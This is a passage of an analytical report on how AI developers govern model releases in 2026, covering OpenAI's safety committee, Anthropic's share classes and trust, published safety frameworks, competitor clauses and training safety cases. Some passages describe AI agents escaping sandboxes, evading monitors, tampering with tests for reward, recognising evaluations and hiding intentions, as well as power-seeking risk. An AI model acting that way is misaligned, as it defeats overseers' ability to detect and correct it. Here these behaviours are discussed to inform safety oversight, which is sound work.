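One condition required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He is a technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

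In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained his decision by warning that rapid progress in AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He argued that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that the improved systems would then speed it up further, so that several years of progress might take place within months. He also argued that developers train their systems to obtain as much reward as they can, which could teach the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing.

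Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He gave the numbers to communicate his beliefs and did not claim to have a precise model behind them. They cover the whole industry, which OpenAI's committee can only partly influence. He thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination between governments, though a single developer could do a good deal by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing its evidence.

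Christiano estimates the risk and judges it too high, but he doesn't say what level would be "acceptable". The 2025 conditions do not require the committee to name a level either. Two members could therefore agree on every fact about a model but disagree about releasing it because they have different limits in mind.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic has no foundation above it. It divides power through five classes of shares, which it set out in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November. The table draws on accounts of these filings in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and by thezvi.

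| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
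| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's seven founders control the Class F share through Founder LLC. Each remaining founder has one vote, and a majority decides how to use the share. Four founders can therefore settle any ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, this spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, whose listing concentrated it in Musk.

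The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explained. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering without losing voting power, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Each still has a large interest in the share price, since the holdings that Financial Express lists were worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from a launch but does not entirely remove the incentive, because a higher share price also gives them more to donate.

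Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a specialist in global health. If the founders and the trust disagreed, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three. Since a board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, the trust has, on paper, the final say over who runs the company.

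The trust's position depends on who can change the rules that created it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares exist for such special matters, and their number depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity.

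If that reading is right, public investors can't remove the trust unless insiders agree, but insiders may be able to remove it without the public's agreement. The trust is then well protected against a fund manager who wants faster growth, but less so against the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Much would depend on the employees, who own stock and so are not neutral. They might defend the trust if the founders seemed to be abandoning the mission, or they might see the trustees as outsiders about to wreck the company.

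The Class F and Class E shares expire once most of the founders have left, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

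Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. A structure designed to make the board more independent of management has thus allowed a senior manager to help choose directors.

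### What the trust can do about a release

The trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they could first tell the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace the four they had elected. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive to stop the release, or replace him. All this would have to happen before the launch, and the trustees would need enough technical information to be confident that they were right.

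Short of replacing directors, the trust can only advise. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether to release a model and had to inform the board and the trust beforehand. Advice from people who can replace most of the board may carry considerable weight, and the trustees reportedly played a part in the rollout of the Mythos model. But management knows that the trustees would struggle to use the threat of replacing the board in a dispute about one model, because carrying it out would throw the whole company into crisis.

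OpenAI's committee has nearly the opposite powers. It can stop one model without disturbing anything else, but it can't replace a director who ignores its concerns. The committee's power is more useful in the week of a launch, while the trust's matters more over several years because it can choose directors who care about safety before any dispute arises. In thezvi's view, the trust has not used that opportunity well, since it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

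Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience because drug companies must prove their products safe before selling them. Neither man is known as an AI specialist, so they will depend on others to explain the technical evidence, and most of the people who can do so work for management.

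### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils of Google staff. In 2024 an investor, Trillium Asset Management, proposed that Google's parent, Alphabet, add AI to the charter of its board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of all Alphabet votes through shares with ten votes each, so such a proposal has little chance unless they support it.

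Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls a clear majority of its votes. Under the company's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team approves a model for release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. If Meta's directors tried to hold back a model that Zuckerberg was determined to release, he could vote them out. Shareholder activists have little influence. They raised children's safety at annual meetings for years while Meta resisted, according to The Straits Times. The company agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, so its weak board did eventually cost it money, but only after the harm was done.

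Microsoft is the exception among the large companies, because each share has one vote and no shareholder has control. Its Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates. The board's committee on environmental, social and public policy matters oversees what Microsoft calls responsible AI, which covers fairness and privacy as well as severe risks. In principle, Microsoft's shareholders could replace directors who took too much risk, but they bear only part of any harm, so they could also replace directors for taking too little.

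Musk controls SpaceX and, through it, xAI. In a framework published in August 2025, before the merger, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, like the risk owners in other industries. But it is difficult for anyone to challenge those employees' decisions independently when one person runs the company and controls the votes.

### Approving a policy and setting a limit

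A board can approve a safety policy without deciding how much risk it will accept. Anthropic's board comes closest to having a formal role. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its directors had to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed them. At OpenAI, the committee oversees practices and thresholds that management develops, and it can impose something stricter in a particular case. The frameworks of Google, Meta and Microsoft leave decisions about individual models to staff or executives, and xAI's divides responsibility among its employees.

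The directors themselves do not adopt a risk tolerance in any of these documents. They may have set one in private, but a private limit is easy to revise when a valuable model exceeds it, because nobody outside the boardroom would notice.

Management therefore has more influence than the formal powers suggest. If executives write the thresholds, choose the tests and estimate the remaining risk, the board first considers the question after most of it has been decided. Directors can still say no, but unless they have already adopted a risk tolerance that gives them a reason, they have to find one themselves.

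### Whether independent guardians do too little or too much

Critics usually complain that bodies like the trust and the committee do too little. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that people who are supposed to raise the company's valuation on one board were never likely to put the mission first on the other. On this view, Christiano's appointment technically satisfied the agreement but barely changed the board's balance. Like ordinary directors, members of these bodies also depend on what management shows them, so even a conscientious member may approve a dangerous release.

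The paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk* argues the opposite, that independent guardians of a company's mission may do too much and defeat it. The title refers to the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000 in a deal that created an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept the ice cream on sale there, and the independent board sued Unilever. After taking a stand on principle, the board had less control over the brand than before.

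Suppose a trust dismissed most of an AI developer's board to stop a launch. Investors might withhold money for the next data centre, and the best engineers might take their knowledge to a company with fewer scruples. The model would then reach the public a few months later under another name and with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's nonprofit board faced some of this pressure in 2023, when it dismissed Altman and he returned within days. A trust or board that foresees such a reaction may decide never to use its powers.

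The argument has limits. Deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model is central to an AI developer's stated purpose, whereas where a company sells ice cream has little to do with whether it is safe to eat. The argument also assumes that the guardian's reluctance does more harm than it prevents. If a model might cause a catastrophe, damage to the company could be acceptable, especially if rivals are some way behind. Executives also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the prospect of a revolt, because they can use it to discourage any intervention, even a justified one.

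Still, the comparison is a good reason to give guardians limited powers that they can use without bringing down the company. A committee that can delay one model for a month is less likely to provoke a walkout than a trust whose only real power is to replace the board. Written limits also help. If the directors have stated in advance the most risk they will accept, a guardian that enforces the limit is doing its job, and staff and investors had fair warning. A guardian that acts on its own judgement, as OpenAI's committee can, will find it harder to prove that it hasn't overstepped, but it can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

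Members of Meta's Oversight Board have argued for oversight that is binding and independently funded, and their own board is an example of both. Meta created the board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the board took its first cases in 2020. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's wider policy recommendations but may reject them. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so it can't take that money back if it disagrees with a ruling.

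OpenAI's committee has binding power but must get its resources from the company it oversees, although the Foundation can insist on them. Anthropic's trust can choose directors but can only advise on models. Neither body can both decide individual cases and draw on a separate fund to investigate them. Such a fund would matter most to OpenAI's committee, which could then hire its own testers without asking management.

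Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial model for overseeing AI releases. The board usually reviews a decision after Meta has made it, and Meta can restore a deleted post if the board disagrees. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a reviewer of AI releases would have to rule beforehand, often within days and with incomplete test results. Meta also decided which questions the board may hear, and the board was not set up to judge the launch of a new AI model. An endowment can prevent a company from cutting off its overseer's funding, but the company may still exclude its most expensive decisions from review.

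## Published safety frameworks: which requirements can be waived

Boards have not published a risk tolerance, so a developer's safety framework contains the most specific public limits on its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some laws now require large developers to publish and follow one. Where a law only requires a company to follow its own framework, a safeguard that the framework says the company "may" use remains optional.

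### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Cyberattack capability is a useful risk to follow through the frameworks because OpenAI has already placed models at its top level for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating both the search for useful security flaws and the writing of code that exploits them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

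OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability must also have them during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, it must stop developing that model.

The Critical level does not forbid a release. OpenAI first applied it to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and then to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

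To decide which level a model has reached, OpenAI runs automated tests that indicate whether it may be close to one, then asks experts to investigate in more depth. The result depends on the attacker the testers have in mind. A model that adds little to a government hacking unit may help a novice a great deal, so two honest teams could place the same model at different levels. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers map the stages of an attack and state the skills, tools and resources they assume the attacker has.

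OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no number, so the phrase could mean stopping 95 or 99 of every 100 attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, but management makes the final one, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted. The Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release.

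OpenAI may soon change these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. There was no sign of it by early December, and OpenAI was still rating new models by the old levels in November. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers compliance with Californian and European law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

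### Cyberattacks in the other frameworks

The other five developers define the danger differently. The table paraphrases their rules, using the 2025 versions for all except Anthropic.

| Developer and version | Ability that triggers safeguards | If the safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | No general release until an internal body accepts the case for safety |
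| Meta, February 2025 | Automated break-ins to well-protected company networks; automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software; large-scale fraud | No release if the model helps significantly; no further development if it would "uniquely enable" the harm and Meta cannot prevent that |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Pause in development and deployment until safeguards catch up |
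| xAI, August 2025 | No separate level of hacking ability; a limit on how often the model answers restricted requests | The model fails xAI's criterion for deployment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | No requirement specific to cyberattacks |

All the companies in the table except Anthropic also revised their frameworks in 2026, and some of these rules may have become stricter. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document in April and still covers cybersecurity. Meta described it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as significantly more rigorous. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) retains thresholds for offensive cyber operations, though Microsoft expects to revise it significantly as the science develops.

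Google tests for dangerous abilities with "early-warning evaluations", which should alert it before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for some areas of risk. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this change and the stronger security standard that came with it. But it called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

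Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no threshold for cyberattacks, so however capable a model is at hacking, the framework does not oblige the company to add safeguards. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic may still choose to assess cyberattacks in its regular reports on risk, and it has a separate usage policy for other dangers. The omission is surprising because its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives cyberattacks as an example of a harm that depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them.

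### xAI's numerical limits

xAI is the only one of the six to have put numbers on acceptable behaviour. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that xAI wanted it to refuse. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a set of tests that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

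Anyone with the test questions can check these limits, unlike "sufficiently minimize". However, they permit a lot. If each rewording of a restricted request had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of success. A model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time on MASK would also pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risk from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. xAI also did not firmly commit to its numbers, which it introduced as thresholds that it "may utilize".

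xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which dates from June, borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI. The company now assesses how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as deceiving its users, and whether it has abilities with both good and bad uses, including offensive hacking.

### How competitor clauses work

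OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its own requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

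Suppose a rival releases a cyber model whose safeguards stop 20 attacks in 100, while OpenAI's stop 95. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, because the attackers it used to stop would have used the rival's model instead. The conditions that sound strictest are therefore easiest to meet just after a competitor has released a poorly protected model. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, since customers, regulators and staff would know that OpenAI had lowered its standard and could ask why.

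Anthropic's clause works the other way round, because its strictest commitments take effect only if competitors are far enough behind or take the same precautions. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as necessary. It also commits to following its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

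The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. If models normally improved by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the speed would mean improving by a factor of 81, which is two years' progress in one.

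After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless somebody caught up. The competitor clause did not require this, because having the best model on the market does not mean having one that can replace a research staff.

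Google, Meta and Microsoft took competitors into account less openly. In February 2025 Google wrote that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's term "uniquely enable" has much the same effect, because if a competitor's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's cannot uniquely enable it. Microsoft's February 2025 assessment considered how much help a model gave beyond the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Under these rules, when a rival releases something dangerous, a company can conclude that its own model never reached the threshold, without announcing an exception. Outsiders would find out if OpenAI used its clause, although the clause looks more permissive.

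xAI's 2025 limits did not vary with what competitors did, though a company that "may" apply a limit hardly needs a competitor clause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

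The promise stayed in place through several revisions, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its website. In October 2024, Anthropic's first compliance review found, among other things, that the company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic published both. But if a company can amend a standard a week before it first has to meet it, the decision to amend is not really independent of the decision to launch.

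In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, for example, a developer whose models can automate research should be able to protect them against the strongest governments' hackers and show that its own chief executive can't easily misuse them. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are more modest and rely on published goals, regular reports and some outside review.

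The goals appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. That goal was specific and demanding, but Anthropic could meet another, to launch some ambitious security research projects, just by starting them. It later replaced that one with more detailed goals. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to say so, but it doesn't have to stop anything.

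Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its estimate of the residual risk and its reasons for believing that the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide how to proceed with development and release. If the argument that rivals pose the risk anyway plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, which gives the trust more than an advisory role in those cases. But the same two executives prepare the decision, so they are the first to judge whether the argument about rivals was important enough to need the trust's approval.

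Anthropic's Risk Reports do not have to coincide with launches, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust the power to demand a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

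Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

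This argument has some force. A company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it at the last minute, and under version 3.0 the public learns more about Anthropic's reasoning than it did before. But the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on Anthropic's view of its rivals. The company would have had to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, so it had a strong reason to finish them early. Under the new policy, if Anthropic falls behind on safeguards, it can cite a competitor as a reason not to stop.

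Some critics reject the strategy behind the argument. Amodei maintains that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic must also race towards more powerful AI to stay influential, which encourages everyone else to race too. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them does not justify a faster race.

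In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free" to pause whenever it thought fit. In November 2026 it suspended the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This weakens the argument that stopping alone would harm a developer too much, at least for a pause of a few weeks, though a year-long pause might be different. The pause was also voluntary, so executives can reverse it without changing the policy. Amodei wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model. Anthropic required itself to do this in 2023, but now relies mainly on its own willingness.

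### The five tests

The next table applies the five tests of a non-negotiable requirement to each company's rules on cyberattacks, except for Anthropic, where it applies them to the whole policy. It uses the same versions of the frameworks as before, as well as the powers of OpenAI's committee and the later analysis of Google's framework.

| Developer | Fixed in advance | Measurable | Safe from waiver by those who profit | Separate, visible changes | Outside check |
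|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: levels, but not the strength of safeguards | Partly: test scores, then judgement | Partly: management decides, but the committee can halt a release | Partly: published versions, plus a competitor clause with public notice | Partly: a board committee, with outside assessors promised |
| Anthropic | Partly: thresholds, with few fixed safeguards | Mostly no: "strong argument" | No: two executives usually decide | Yes: board approval and a published list of changes | Partly: a yearly check of procedure and some outside reviews |
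| Google DeepMind | Partly: levels, but not the strength of safeguards | Mostly no: "severe" harm | No: internal bodies decide | Partly: published versions, the latest without an announcement | Little |
| Meta | Yes: named outcomes and consequences | Partly: tests, then judgement | No: a leadership team decides | Partly: published versions, with a threshold that depends on other models | Little |
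| Microsoft | Partly: levels, but not the strength of safeguards | Partly: tests, then judgement | No: executives or their delegates decide | Partly: published versions, with an assessment that depends on other models | Partly: internal audit |
| xAI | Partly: numbers that it "may" use | Yes | No: the company decides whether to apply them | Partly: published versions, which xAI planned to adjust continuously | Little |

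The frameworks are weakest in how they handle waivers of safety requirements. At Anthropic, two people usually decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and one of them is the chief executive, who owns shares worth billions of dollars. Only OpenAI gives a body outside management the power to stop a particular release.

Requirements are often worded loosely enough that a company can depart from them without a waiver. Anthropic says it "will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders can tell if it misses a deadline. But it says only that it "will strive to avoid" weakening its goals merely because it has failed to reach them, and that it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments on a draft. If it weakened its goals for that reason and skipped the outside comments in a given year, it would be hard to show that it had broken its policy. Across these documents,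 companies tend to use firm verbs for publishing and reporting, and softer ones for the level of safety they must reach. They have a good reason, since they control what they publish but can't guarantee that no attacker will get through. They could still promise not to release a model whose safeguards fail a stated test, because they control that too.

### Safety cases and requirements for training

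Most of these requirements take effect when a company releases a model, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its proposals for making training itself safer.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Other industries with dangerous technology have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

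Whoever writes a safety case starts with a claim, such as that a training run will not lead to a harmful attack on an outside computer. They state the conditions under which it holds, including the model's tools and the length of the run, and divide it into smaller claims that tests can support. One might be that the model can't leave its sandbox, the closed computing environment it works in. Another might be that a monitor would detect an escape in time for someone to stop the run. The writer also has to show that the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one, and answer the reasons to think they might fail together.

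In an invented example, agents escape from the sandbox in 1 training run in 50, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, 1 run in 1,000 leads to an unnoticed escape, so a company with 200 runs a year should expect one every five years. But an agent capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the company should expect two unnoticed escapes a year. Separate tests of the sandbox and the monitor on ordinary failures would not reveal this higher miss rate.

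The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of OpenAI's proposals, the first of which is to train models to behave as intended. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and models sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for example by tampering with the test. OpenAI recommends cleaning up the training tasks and penalising cheating. It also recommends tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting levels that block further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor it.

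The second part is containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model still in training, and test any outside service the model could reach. The third is live monitoring, with alerts to someone on call, automatic pausing of dangerous runs, and records of the agents' actions that neither agents nor staff can alter.

These measures are unusually concrete, and an outsider with access could check many of them, but they are not yet binding. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules. It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier stage in which a model learns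 from large amounts of text or the model's later use inside the company. Thezvi was not sure the measures would be enough, but thought carrying them out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

By November OpenAI had put some of this into effect. It said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also concluded that, given its current safeguards, it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system to test whether it can contain them.

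OpenAI has also offered to let outside organisations assess its safety cases for training, internal use and release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that some assessments could last weeks or months, and that the assessors could also investigate serious incidents. OpenAI and the assessors would agree in advance on what to examine, and access would be limited to protect security and intellectual property. The assessments could provide the outside check that most frameworks lack, but OpenAI could use its say over their scope to exclude the most awkward questions.

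At the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to exceed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To exceed the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what the model was doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. Common standards would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training to its own disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

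The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a hacking test, it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the improvement that models gain from reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

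## Laws and formal agreements: what boards must do

Altman and Brockman's limits are only a proposal, but courts and regulators can already hold developers and their boards to some duties. Most of these concern how a company monitors and manages its risks, and very few concern how much risk it may take.

### The duty to oversee safety

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever the company does business. OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, so Delaware court rulings don't bind their boards, although courts in other states often follow those rulings.

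Delaware's main rule on board oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors break the rule if they make no real attempt to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders seldom succeed with these "Caremark claims", which Delaware judges call "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law", as the legal news site Mondaq (2021) noted.

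One of the rare exceptions involved the ice cream company Blue Bell. Listeria bacteria in its products killed three customers, and the company had to recall everything it sold and close its factories for months, as Mondaq recounts. A shareholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019 in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so its business depended on that ice cream being safe to eat. Yet according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Managers reported to the directors on general operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, JD Supra explained.

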